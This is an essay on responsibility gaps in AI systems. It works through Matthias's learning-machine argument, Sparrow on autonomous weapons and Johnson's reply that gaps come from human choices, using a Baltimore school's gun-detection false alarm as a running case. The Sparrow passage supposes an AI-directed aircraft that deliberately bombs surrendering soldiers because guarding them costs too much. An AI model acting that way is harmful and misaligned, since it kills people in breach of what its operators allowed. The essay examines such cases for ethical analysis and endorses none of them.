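# Responsibility gaps in AI-embedded systems: how human decisions create them and how people can close them

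## What it means to be responsible, and what it requires

A responsibility gap occurs when a harm seems to call for someone to be responsible, but no one meets the conditions for responsibility. Philosophers discuss such gaps in companies, committees, governments and artificial intelligence. In the case of AI, Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people cannot fairly be held responsible for machines they can no longer control. There is no gap when a storm flattens a house despite all reasonable precautions. The owner may want someone to blame, but *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) points out that everyone in the debate agrees this would be unreasonable. Da Silva describes a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that people can justifiably assign and the amount that a case seems to demand. On that description, a gap can be partial, because several people may each bear some responsibility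 and the total may still be less than the case seems to demand.

Much of the disagreement about responsibility gaps comes from people meaning different things by "responsible". A false alarm at a school in Maryland shows how these meanings differ.

### A false alarm at Kenwood High School

On the evening of October 20, 2025, four teenagers were waiting for a ride home outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County. One of them was holding a bag of chips. Omnilert's gun-detection software, which scans images from the school system's cameras, flagged a possible gun.

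Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. Within two minutes, three safety officials, two from the school system and one working with the county police, reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's assigned police officer, who phoned the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The students say that police pointed guns at them, ordered them to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them.

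The principal had not noticed the cancellation. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, the state's inspector general for education found that anyone who opened the alert on a phone and enlarged the image could easily miss the text message canceling it. In November 2026 the four students sued, alleging that officials "unleashed this technology on their own students with no standards or protocols" against false alerts (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*).

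People have asked at least five questions about that evening: who caused what happened, whose job it was to stop it, who is to blame, who owes the students an explanation, and who has to pay. There is no reason to expect the same answer to all five.

### Six senses of the word

*Causal responsibility* means having contributed to an outcome. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) illustrates it with a careful scientist who is carrying a tube of toxins when a fly gets in her eye. She stumbles, the tube breaks and her colleagues die. She caused the deaths, but nobody would think of punishing her.

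*Role responsibility* means the duties that come with a position. The same scientist may have the job of checking the tubes for cracks. If she checks them every morning and no tube ever breaks, she has a role responsibility but no harm to answer for. At Kenwood the roles were fairly clear on paper. Central safety staff decided whether to validate or cancel an alert, and only they were supposed to notify the police. Principals received the same alerts "for awareness purposes". The principal, whose report set the police response in motion, therefore had no assigned part in deciding whether there was a gun.

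*Culpability* means deserving blame for a wrong or careless act, even if it harms no one. Suppose a hiker throws a large rock off a cliff, knowing that people may be below, and it lands in an empty field. She deserves blame for the throw, though she injured no one, neglected no official duty and owes no compensation. Some philosophers go further and hold that an act's consequences never add to the blame, so the hiker would be no more blameworthy if the rock had killed someone. Most people's reactions to accidents suggest that they disagree.

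*Answerability* means owing others an explanation for an outcome, whether or not one is to blame. A surgeon whose patient dies despite faultless treatment still owes the family an explanation, and would wrong them by giving none.

In everyday politics, *accountability* can mean almost anything good. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it narrowly enough to test, as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Some scholars would leave out the possibility of consequences, but Bovens keeps it because it separates being held to account from merely handing over information. The consequences can be informal, and they can come from someone other than the forum.

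By this test, publishing information is not enough. The school system's update gave the public a timeline, which helps anyone who wants to hold officials to account, but publishing a notice does not oblige officials to answer questions. The inspector general's investigation comes much closer to meeting the test. Investigators questioned staff, found no attendance records for the training that officials said they had given, and set a deadline for a written reply. Accountability also does not presuppose guilt, since an agency head whose books are in order must still show them to the auditor.

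*Liability* is a legal duty to pay compensation or face punishment. An employer may have to pay for damage caused by an employee's carelessness, even if the employer did nothing wrong, and under strict liability a claimant need not prove fault. In the Kenwood suit, which the students' lawyers describe in the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, the plaintiffs seek compensatory damages, which cover a loss, and punitive damages, which are meant to punish and make sense only if a defendant behaved badly. The defendants include the company, the county, the school board and individual officials, and the claims against them remain allegations.

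These distinctions narrow the dispute about AI mainly to culpability and, for some writers, answerability. Nobody seriously doubts that people cause AI systems to exist, or that engineers have duties when they build them. A remedy for a gap in either culpability or answerability may leave a gap in the other. As Da Silva notes, a good explanation of how a harm came about does not obviously satisfy someone who is owed redress.

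### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually name two conditions that a person must meet to deserve blame. The control condition is that the person could influence what happened. The epistemic condition is that the person knew, or should have known, what might happen.

One natural reading of the control that responsibility requires is that the person could have acted differently. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt tried to refute this in 1969 with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* recounts. Jones is considering whether to do something. Unknown to him, Black will make him do it if he wavers. Jones goes ahead on his own, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems fully responsible because he acted for his own reasons. Philosophers still argue about whether the example works. In accidents involving machines, the more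 ordinary difficulty is that each person controls only part of what happens. For example, an officer who drives to a report of an armed person controls how he approaches the scene, but not what the caller left out.

The epistemic condition has produced the harder disputes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a case in which John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill. Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. To be blameworthy, it seems he must be aware of what he is doing, what makes it wrong and what may follow, and perhaps also of some alternative.

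Philosophers disagree about how precisely a person must foresee a harm to be responsible for it. Some require that he expect the very kind of event that occurred, such as a broken arm, while others think it enough that he expect someone to get hurt. The difference matters greatly for AI because no one could have predicted that the software would flag that student's hand, at that angle, on that evening, but it was entirely predictable that it would flag harmless objects. The Banner reports that staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. By the stricter standard, almost nobody who works with such software foresees the harm it does, though almost everybody who has seen its record does by the looser one. The looser standard fits ordinary judgement better, since we do not excuse a man who fires a gun into a crowd just because he did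 not know whom he would hit.

To decide whether someone is responsible for a harm, many philosophers ask what that person could reasonably have foreseen, even if the danger wasn't on their mind at the time. If responsibility required actual awareness, a babysitter who forgot a child's allergy and served the wrong food would have an excuse, and people could escape blame by deliberately not thinking about risks, which seems wrong. But what a person can reasonably foresee depends on what others have told them. In the Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), the students' lawyers allege that the alert gave a 90% probability of a gun. Someone who saw that figure and did not know the software's record would have had good reason to hurry.

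### Tracing responsibility to an earlier decision

People often fail both conditions at the moment of the harm but still seem responsible. In *The Place of the Trace*, Murray describes a driver at three times the legal alcohol limit who leads police on a chase, nearly hits two pedestrians and rams several police cars. At the wheel he barely knows what he is doing and has no real self-control. But he met both conditions when he started drinking, so people hold him responsible for the chase because of that earlier choice, a form of reasoning called tracing.

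Tracing applies to knowledge as well as control. If John's employer gave him a booklet about the gym's equipment and he threw it away unread, his ignorance about the button is his own doing and no longer fully excuses him. The missing training records at Kenwood matter for the same reason. A principal's ignorance of how cancellations arrive can be traced to the principal if they skipped a session on it, or to whoever should have arranged a proper session if nobody offered one.

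Critics doubt that tracing can explain every case it is used to explain. A ship's captain, for example, might slip into a daydream on a familiar route and hit submerged rocks. She would seem responsible, but she never chose to daydream, and there is no earlier decision to trace her responsibility to. The philosopher Matt King raises a related problem about negligence, which means running a risk without noticing it. If the drunk driver never realised, while drinking, that he might end up driving, then his decision to drink was negligent too. Tracing would have to explain his responsibility for that decision by an earlier one, which may need explaining in the same way. King concludes that responsibility for negligence, if it exists, must have some other explanation. Murray replies that there are at least two kinds of negligence, and that one of them cannot be explained without tracing.

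Whoever is right about the captain, a trace has to end at a moment when a person had control and could have foreseen harm of roughly the kind that followed. Organisations that use AI produce many moments that might qualify. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert. Someone chose that distribution list, and someone decided how the cancellation would reach the people on it. Those decisions look much more like choosing to pour a drink than like drifting into a daydream.

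### Before the harm and after it

All of this concerns backward-looking responsibility, for harm already done. Forward-looking responsibility is the duty to prevent harm, and people can assign it without finding anyone guilty. A week after the incident, the school system told administrators to take any concern about an alert directly to a senior official, and the police promised to remind school officers of the after-hours procedure. The inspector general later recommended that everyone view alerts in the same app and that executive staff and police train twice a year. The students want both kinds of responsibility, through damages for what happened and a court order barring such software until the county has adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations.

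When someone holds a forward-looking duty, later investigators know whom to ask and what standard to judge by. An official who must make sure that cancellations reach every recipient cannot easily say afterwards that it was nobody's job. Sometimes, though, something plainly needs doing and no one in particular has the duty to do it. Philosophers call this a duty gap, and Da Silva distinguishes it from a responsibility gap because the two can require different solutions.

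### What counts as an AI-embedded system

An AI-embedded system is a product, service or procedure with an AI component, including the people and rules that make it work. Examples include a driverless car and a hospital's procedure for reading scans with the help of software. *What’s my role* (2024), a study of safety-critical systems, describes their AI elements as replacing some or all of a human function. Where they replace only part of it, a person has to do the rest, and the function fails if that person fails to do so.

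The Kenwood case shows why people should be counted as part of an AI-embedded system. The detector's alerts almost never warranted a call to the police, so it would have been useless or even harmful if every alert had summoned them. The county could use it only because reviewers checked the alerts and dismissed nearly all of them, which made the reviewers as much a part of the system as the cameras. Other people shaped the result less directly. Developers built the detector, and testers measured its errors, or should have. The school system, as deployer, bought it and wrote the rules for alerts, the safety staff oversaw it, and someone had to maintain the software and keep the staff's training current. An article on AIhub locates human decisions in "every training run, every permission boundary, every deployment choice".

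This definition leaves open whether gaps come from people or from technology, because a person can be part of a system and still lack the control or knowledge that blame requires.

The technology does bring something new, because in many of these systems nobody writes the rules the software follows. Matthias gives the example of a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images of cells. A traditional programmer would have to describe what a cancer cell looks like in dots of light and dark, which no one can do well. Developers can instead collect thousands of images that doctors have labelled and set up a formula with a very large number of adjustable values. A training program runs an image through the formula, compares the result with the doctor's label and shifts the values slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the formula sorts most images correctly, including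 new ones. Its "rule" is spread across all those values, so an engineer who inspects them usually cannot tell why it classed a particular cell as cancerous.

People still decide which images to use, whose labels to trust, and which mistakes matter most. In Matthias's example, the makers made sure the program would hardly ever miss a cancer, but took much less care to prevent false alarms, which can frighten healthy patients and cost them money. In doing so, they chose whom to expose to which risk. But some systems keep learning after they leave the factory. Sony's 1999 robot dog AIBO learned to respond to its owner's phrases and adapted its walk to the shape of the owner's house, so its behaviour came to depend on homes its engineers had never seen.

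## The argument that learning machines leave no one responsible

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argues that no one can fairly answer for the harm in several examples, including AIBO. He begins with ordinary machines, where the manufacturer passes control to the operator by describing in a manual how the device behaves in normal use. Even a candle comes with an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody who lights a candle expects it to explode.

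Matthias then describes an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. If a conference occupies the 34th floor for a week, the system learns to leave idle elevators there, then has to adapt again when the conference ends. It learns by trial and error, so it makes some errors even when it works as designed. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and missing his meeting costs a great deal of money. No operator gave a wrong command. The manufacturer can reply that the system had changed its own settings since installation, so nobody could have predicted or prevented the wait.

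The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had control over what led to it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives in light of them.
2. When a machine changes its own rules in operation, neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation, so neither has that control.
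3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. Therefore, when such a machine causes harm without being defective or misused, no one is responsible.

Matthias supports the second premise by describing how programming has changed. Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect and correct every instruction, so any error is the programmer's. But someone who trains a neural network can only feed it examples and test the results, and even those tests go out of date if the network keeps learning in use. A supervisor cannot always restore control either. For example, nobody could direct sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor building in real time. Matthias says little about the third premise, because his subject is the human side of the relationship.

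He concludes that society must either give up learning machines or accept a responsibility gap. He thinks giving them up is unrealistic because fixed programs cannot handle tasks such as planetary exploration, traffic control and automated diagnosis. But he also thinks it would be unjust to blame makers or operators for what they could not control, so he calls for changes in moral practice and law. In 2023 he told The Irish Times, in *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI*, that the gap was "widening into a responsibility abyss". The same article quotes the philosopher John Danaher, who thinks some gaps might be a good thing.

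Another of Matthias's examples suggests that the gap is less new than he implies. A technician on Earth steers a Mars rover by radio, with signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost. This rover does not learn, so learning machines did not introduce losses for which nobody is responsible, though they may make such losses much more common.

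### Sparrow's argument about weapons

Accepting a gap is hardest to defend when the harm is a killing. In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has not malfunctioned. It has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, but they do not justify the attack. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime. Sparrow asks whom they could charge for the AI's attack, and rules out three candidates.

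The programmers would be to blame if they had been careless. But if they warned buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever deploys it takes on that risk. More importantly, a weapon that learns from experience can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for these choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

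The commanding officer seems to be the only person left to hold responsible. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that shells may land off target and is responsible for the deaths they cause. Sparrow agrees that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were similar enough to artillery for officers to be responsible in the same way. He thinks the comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders would then influence the attack without determining it. A court would be punishing the officer for a decision he did not make.

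Sparrow holds that it makes sense to hold a machine responsible only if it makes sense to punish it, and that punishment requires suffering. Docking a robot's wages or destroying it would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy, and only if we would owe it compensation if it turned out to be innocent. A machine that met this standard would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of soldiers would defeat the purpose of building it, which was to avoid losing people.

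Sparrow adds a premise about war. Respect for an enemy requires that someone be responsible for the decision to kill him, and his relatives are entitled to know who it was and why. Accidents happen in any war, but a weapon that typically leaves no one responsible violates this requirement, so using it is wrong. Sparrow therefore accepts, at least for weapons, the option of giving up the machine, which Matthias dismissed.

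The argument requires a weapon independent enough that the programmer and the officer are not responsible for what it does, but not independent enough to be responsible itself. Sparrow compares such a weapon to a child soldier, who makes decisions without fully understanding their moral significance. He says that when children fight, civilians die and no one is responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses the same example but concludes that most people would hold the officer responsible even though he could not control the child. That judgement seems right. Sparrow could answer that the officer is to blame only for arming the child, but the risk of civilian deaths is what makes arming a child so dangerous.

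Sparrow also assumes that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. Yet a hired killer acts autonomously, and both he and his client are responsible for the murder. The cases differ because the client intended the death and Sparrow's officer did not. Still, an agent's autonomy does not by itself remove the responsibility of the person who set it to work. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also rejects Sparrow's conclusion, arguing that the military chain of command offers a way to determine who is responsible.

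### What a person must control

In *Learning robots and human responsibility*, Marino and Tamburrini (2006) object that Matthias has "overstretched" the control requirement. Courts hold parents and pet owners responsible for some damage their children and animals do, even when no clear causal chain leads back to the parent or owner. Producers may have to pay for harm to consumers because they expect to profit from the product. Societies have long used such rules where no one is clearly to blame, and Marino and Tamburrini see no reason not to adapt them to learning robots.

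As they acknowledge, this replaces moral responsibility with another kind. A producer that pays because it stood to profit is liable, but not necessarily culpable. The reply still weakens Matthias's argument. He treats morality and law together and claims that traditional concepts cannot bridge the gap, but they can bridge it for liability.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* discusses blame using the example of a driver with epilepsy. He knows he might have a seizure at the wheel but drives anyway, has one, and seriously injures a cyclist. He has no control over the car when it hits her, but he seems responsible because he knowingly took the risk. By the same reasoning, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon, or the owner of a self-driving car, can be responsible for what it does even when they cannot intervene.

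This is a case of tracing. The driver lacked control during the seizure but had it when he decided to drive, so the example refutes only the claim that responsibility requires control at the moment of harm. Matthias comes close to accepting this in a footnote, where he says a manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* a learning elevator without warning of its dangers. He calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. But if a decision to sell can make someone responsible for the harm that follows, it is not a different point. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, and others reply that people can still meet the usual conditions for responsibility.

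Engineers' professional duties are another reason to look at earlier decisions. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* holds that people who hand decisions to a system they cannot fully predict must think even more carefully than other designers about what could go wrong. Marino and Tamburrini want engineers and their professional organisations to evaluate risks and benefits systematically and to blow the whistle when necessary. An engineer who never asked how long the elevators might strand a passenger has neglected such a duty, whatever the system learned later. But if engineers did everything their duty required and harm still followed, the duty gives no reason to blame them.

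Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, question the whole focus on control and knowledge. They cite evidence from cognitive science that people often have limited insight into and control over their own behaviour. If responsibility required full control, people could escape blame for much of what they do even without machines. A workable standard has to allow for imperfect control, and that should also apply to people who build and use AI.

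### Foreseeing a kind of failure

Matthias argues that statistics cannot satisfy the epistemic condition, because even if 97% of elevators operate within 1% of their best performance, a given elevator could still make an error. But the looser standard of foresight requires only that a person can foresee the kind of harm. Being unable to predict when he will have a seizure does not excuse the driver with epilepsy. The owner of a self-driving car also cannot predict a particular crash, but the kinds of accident the car can cause are limited and well known.

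The elevator example shows how much designers can foresee without predicting any particular event. Suppose they tell the system to minimise total waiting time, and a change in its behaviour saves 99 passengers 20 seconds each but makes one passenger wait an extra half hour. The change saves 1,980 seconds and adds 1,800, so the total falls by three minutes and the system has improved by the designers' own measure. Simple arithmetic could have shown them beforehand that their measure allowed this. They could also have limited any single wait to five minutes, as far as the building's traffic allowed, without knowing how the system would adapt.

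Other failures are harder to anticipate, and Marino and Tamburrini explain why with a theory called probably approximately correct learning. A program receives random examples from a fixed source and chooses a rule, *h*. The theory asks which problems a program can learn, with a reasonable amount of computing, so that

$$P[\text{error}(h) \leq \varepsilon] \geq 1-\delta.$$

Here, error(*h*) is the share of new cases from the same source that the rule gets wrong. Developers can make ε and δ as small as they like, but smaller values require more examples. With ε at 0.01 and δ at 0.05, they could be 95% confident that the rule gets at most 1% of new cases wrong.

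But the formula counts mistakes without measuring how bad they are. The one error in a hundred cases might waste a minute or cause a death. The formula also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, which may be false when a robot enters a home unlike any its developers tried. Often developers have no such guarantee, so they test the system on examples they held back and trust that these are representative. Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini (2008), in *Learning robots interacting with humans*, stress that successful learning depends on background assumptions of this sort, which remain conjectures. When the assumptions are wrong, a system can fail badly after passing its tests.

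Foreseeing the kind of failure is therefore enough for responsibility in many cases, including most of Matthias's. He imagines an AIBO that learns that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a child. Anyone can see that a robot moving around an apartment might hit a child, even if nobody expected it to gallop. The premise is stronger where the kind of harm was unforeseeable, and *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* concedes that a responsibility gap may remain in such cases.

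The philosopher Holly Smith uses the term "benighting act" for an act that leaves people to blame for their own ignorance, as John was after throwing away the gym's booklet. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* applies the idea to diagnostic systems whose reasoning doctors cannot inspect. On this view, a hospital is culpably ignorant of something whether it adopts such a system and loses insight into its diagnoses or refuses and keeps the errors and biases of human doctors. This goes too far, because people do not deserve blame for ignorance they could not have avoided. It is fairer to ask whether the hospital skipped a test it could have run.

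### Whether a machine could be responsible

Most philosophers accept the third premise, at least for existing machines. Sparrow accepts it because machines cannot suffer punishment. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* agrees that a responsible agent must be able to feel the effects of other people's reactions, but adds that this is not enough, since dogs feel pain and nobody holds a dog morally responsible for knocking over a vase. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, emphasise instead that a moral agent must be able to recognise moral reasons and act on them, which they think autonomous machines typically cannot do.

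A few writers disagree or leave the possibility open. The philosopher Christian List has argued that AI systems could be moral agents. This view gets some support from the fact that many philosophers think a company can deserve blame, although it has no feelings apart from those of its members. If they are right, Sparrow's suffering test is too strict. *From coder to creator* (Matthias 2009) avoids the question of machine minds by proposing criteria for holding machines responsible in a purely legal sense.

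We also cannot safely rule out that a machine could suffer. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes a scientist who replaces a person's nerve cells one at a time with chips that do exactly the same work. If the person still feels pain at the end, being made of silicon does not prevent something from feeling pain. This would not show that any existing system feels anything. And even if a machine were responsible, that would not automatically relieve the people behind it of responsibility, as the example of the hired killer illustrates.

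### Four gaps instead of one

Matthias and Sparrow focus mainly on blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) call them "fatalists" for treating the gap as new and intractable, and argue that there are at least four gaps with different causes.

In a *culpability gap*, people contribute to an avoidable harm but each has a legitimate excuse. A car with automated driving may depend on its driver, its manufacturer, a software supplier, a machine-learning company, data from other drivers and the agencies that set standards. If it crashes, perhaps no one person could have predicted or prevented the crash. Both the system's learning and the number of people involved add to the difficulty.

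A *moral accountability gap* is a loss of what the previous section called answerability. A doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis may be unable to explain it to the patient because neither she nor the developers can understand how the system reached it. Trade secrecy can have the same effect even when the developers understand their system. So can a workplace where people have no occasion to explain themselves to each other.

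The *public accountability gap* arises when officials cannot explain their decisions to a forum such as a court or parliament. Caseworkers once had considerable discretion over individual benefit claims, but much of it has passed to programmers who turn legislation into software and analysts who manage the data, often at private firms that the public cannot question. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who reports that contractors for some US states could not or would not explain errors in the states' welfare systems.

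An *active responsibility gap* concerns duties to prevent harm. It can arise when people do not recognise their duty. A technology manager, for example, may believe that her job is to make convenient products and that their effects on privacy or political freedom are not her concern. A gap can also arise when people recognise their duty but cannot or do not fulfil it. Soldiers with a new AI weapon may know the law but lack the training to follow it, or the strength to resist pressure from their superiors.

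This last gap differs from the others because failing to notice a duty can itself be blameworthy, so it is not a responsibility gap in the strict sense. It may still help produce the others, since a manager who thinks harm is not her concern is unlikely to insist on keeping records or explaining decisions.

All four can arise in systems that don't learn. Consider a benefits program that combines records from five agencies using fixed rules written by a programmer. One agency misspells a name, another merges two people's files, and the program stops a family's payments. Every instruction can be inspected, so by Matthias's account the programmer should be responsible for any error. But the programmer followed the specification, and each clerk made at most a small mistake. The family cannot find out whom to ask, a problem that bureaucracies created long before computers did.

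### Objections to the concept

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. On their definition, a gap exists when an artificial agent has done something for which blame is fitting, yet no human can be blamed. They argue that in supposed examples, either the harm was an accident and blame is not fitting, or philosophers have overlooked someone who is indirectly to blame because of an earlier decision.

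The objection works against anyone who says that blame really is fitting even though no possible target exists, but not against Da Silva's description, in which a case only *seems* to warrant more responsibility than people can justifiably assign. A strong intuition can be coherent even if it has no proper object. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could still say that such an intuition is mistaken, but they would have to show this case by case.

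In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) examines how philosophers have defined responsibility gaps, concludes that the concept is defective, and replaces it with two others. An *epistemic responsibility gap* is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame. A *control misalignment* is a mismatch in who or what has control. The false alarm at Kenwood High School could illustrate both. Someone may be to blame for making the cancellation easy to miss, even if outsiders struggle to find out who. The principal could bring in the police despite having no role in checking alerts, so control was in the wrong place whether or not anyone deserves blame.

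These concepts are more useful to an investigator or designer than a general worry about gaps, because each suggests something to do, such as keeping better records or changing who can call the police. But Matthias was describing something other than an epistemic gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a pedestrian who steps in chewing gum. Someone dropped it and is to blame, though the pedestrian will never know who. Matthias claims that with learning machines there may be no one to blame. Better records could prove him wrong about a particular case by identifying someone responsible, but they could not help if no one was.

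Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), trace much of the dispute to an older one about blame. One side believes that whether a person is responsible depends on facts about them, such as their control and knowledge, and that blame is appropriate only if it matches those facts. The other side, drawing on the philosopher Peter Strawson's 1962 work, gives priority to the practice of holding people responsible, including reactions such as resentment and gratitude. On this view, there are no separate facts about responsibility that those reactions must match.

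Oimann and Tollon sort seven authors by whether they use the language of capacities, such as control, or of social practices. Sparrow and Heather Roff, who believe in responsibility gaps, start from capacities. So do Danaher, Steven Kraaijeveld and Johannes Himmelreich, whom Oimann and Tollon class as sceptics about gaps. Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh start from social practices and deny that there is a gap. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who starts from practices and believes in a gap, which makes sense, because practices can change to suit new technology.

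If practices settle who is responsible, young children would seem to become responsible as soon as most people began to blame them. Defenders of this view answer that blame must also be fitting, but they then have to explain what makes it fitting without appealing to the child's capacities. Psychological studies have found that people are willing to blame robots, so the same problem arises in a real case. Those who start from capacities can dismiss such reactions as mistakes, but they need to explain why the reactions are reliable when directed at people and not at robots.

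The diagnosis explains why Sparrow and Tigard talk past each other. It does less to explain the disagreement between Sparrow and Himmelreich, who both think responsibility depends on control. Himmelreich argues that a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon controls the risk of harm, and that this is enough to make him responsible even if he cannot control the harm itself. Sparrow thinks control of the risk is enough for artillery, but not for a weapon that chooses its own targets.

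## The argument that responsibility gaps come from human decisions

Matthias thought that society could not realistically give up learning machines and would have to live with a responsibility gap. Johnson (2014) replies in *Technology with No Human Responsibility* that nothing about the machines forces people to accept such a gap. She starts from the business ethicist Richard De George's claim that only the people who build, program, run, own or manage computer systems can be morally responsible for the results. De George also complained that many people treat computing as outside morality, as if whatever engineers can develop will arrive whether or not anyone wants it. Johnson worries that talk of a responsibility gap encourages the same attitude. If funders and researchers expect machines for which no one is responsible, they may not try to design any other kind.

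Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Which technologies people develop, and in what form, depends on their choices as well as on what is technically possible.
2. Putting into use a system that nobody can predict or control is therefore a decision.
3. Accepting that no one is responsible for what the system does is a separate decision, because people could use it and still hold someone responsible.
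4. A responsibility gap arises only if people make both decisions.
5. Therefore, if a gap arises, it comes from human choices and not merely from the complexity of the technology.

### Choices about what to build

The first premise draws on historical and social studies of technology. Scientists, funders, regulators, manufacturers, journalists and the public usually want different things from a new technology, and the design that wins depends on how they settle their differences, even if it later seems to follow naturally from the one before. What is technically possible also depends partly on people, since research tends to stop when nobody pays for it. Johnson cites a 2012 report for the US Department of Defense, which suggested that military robotics would concentrate less on autonomy and more on supporting human decisions.

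This evidence shows that development can go in more than one direction, but not that any one person or group can steer it. Johnson also presents the gap as a problem about future machines, although the passage she quotes from Matthias mentions machines "already in use". If he is right about those, it is too late to prevent the harm they have done, even if earlier choices explain it. Her criticism also fits Matthias better than Sparrow. She thinks both assume that people will use unpredictable machines because of what the machines can accomplish, but Sparrow argues that armies should not use them, which makes sense only if armies have a choice.

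People can refuse to use a system they cannot control, even when no predictable design exists for the task. That may be true of some tasks, and *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem about governing groups of people and AI agents. Refusing could be the wrong choice, because it might mean giving up better diagnoses or safer roads.

The word "autonomous" makes such choices easy to overlook. Johnson and Merel Noorman point out that a military drone may be called autonomous because it takes off, lands and flies between set points on its own. An operator may still have to monitor it in unusual conditions, and landing on an aircraft carrier is very different from choosing whom to attack. Someone told only that the drone is autonomous could easily conclude that no one is in charge of it.

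### Releasing a system and holding no one responsible

The most original part of the argument is its separation of the two decisions. If the owner of an office tower installs Matthias's learning elevators, the owner may accept that nobody can predict where each elevator will wait, and the city may still require the owner to explain long delays and compensate people for them. The elevators' software does not prevent this. Johnson and Noorman conclude that if people ever release machines for which no human can fairly be responsible, they will have chosen both to trust the learning algorithms and to do without practices that assign responsibility. Johnson and Noorman propose the guiding principle that humans remain responsible for what such machines do.

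The argument does not depend on the view that even self-learning algorithms are just human tools, which *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) attributes to some scholars. Johnson allows that people might one day expect robots to explain themselves, or might accept that no human is responsible. But she thinks there are good reasons to keep humans responsible, especially that doing so pushes developers to make their products safe.

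How much the argument proves depends on the kind of responsibility. Johnson means accountability as Bovens defines it. People can make someone accountable or liable by writing a law or a contract. They cannot make someone culpable this way, at least according to philosophers who think culpability depends on a person's control and knowledge. A parliament could make the owner of a tower pay for lightning damage, but it could not make the owner culpable for it. On this view, releasing an unpredictable machine might create a culpability gap that no later decision about responsibility could remove.

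Philosophers who give priority to social practices could extend the argument to blame. But Matthias's complaint was that existing practices would be unjust if they blamed people for things outside their control, and a practice is not just merely because people chose it.

The conclusion also leaves a role for technology. A responsibility gap may need both a human decision and a complex system, just as a forest fire may need both a dropped match and dry wood. If the same company released a conventional elevator with equal care, its engineers could predict far more of what it would do. Complexity therefore helps explain why some decisions lead to gaps and others do not.

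### Causing a gap and being to blame for it

If human decisions produce responsibility gaps, it is tempting to infer that someone is to blame after all. That inference runs together three claims:

- People cause responsibility gaps.
- People are culpable for causing them.
- People are culpable for each harm that falls into a gap.

Johnson's argument supports the claim that people cause responsibility gaps. But the people who made the decisions are culpable for causing a gap only if they could have avoided it, knew or were in a position to know that it would result, and lacked a good enough reason for going ahead.

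If someone is fully culpable for a harm, that harm does not fall into a culpability gap. It is therefore contradictory to say that a complete culpability gap exists and that its creators are to blame for every harm in it. If the gap is only partial, they could be partly to blame for a harm. They could also be fully to blame for a harm that nobody can explain, because the gap in that case is in answerability.

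Suppose a city buys software to assess benefit claims and signs a contract that lets the vendor keep the software's workings secret. The software wrongly rejects a family's claim, and no official can tell them why. The officials who signed the contract are to blame for the missing explanation, because they could have insisted on access and should have known that families would ask. They may not be to blame for the rejection itself if the software makes fewer mistakes than caseworkers did and this mistake came from an error in the family's tax records that nobody could have expected.

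People who are to blame for creating a gap are sometimes also to blame for the harm that follows. The philosopher Philip Pettit worried that people could escape blame by setting up an organisation to do wrong in their place. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks answer that anyone who does this on purpose is indirectly to blame for the result. This seems right. The answer is less clear for a company that has no wish to harm anyone but finds it convenient not to ask what its product might do. Whether that company is to blame for a particular harm depends on what it would have learned by asking.

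### A sound decision that harms someone

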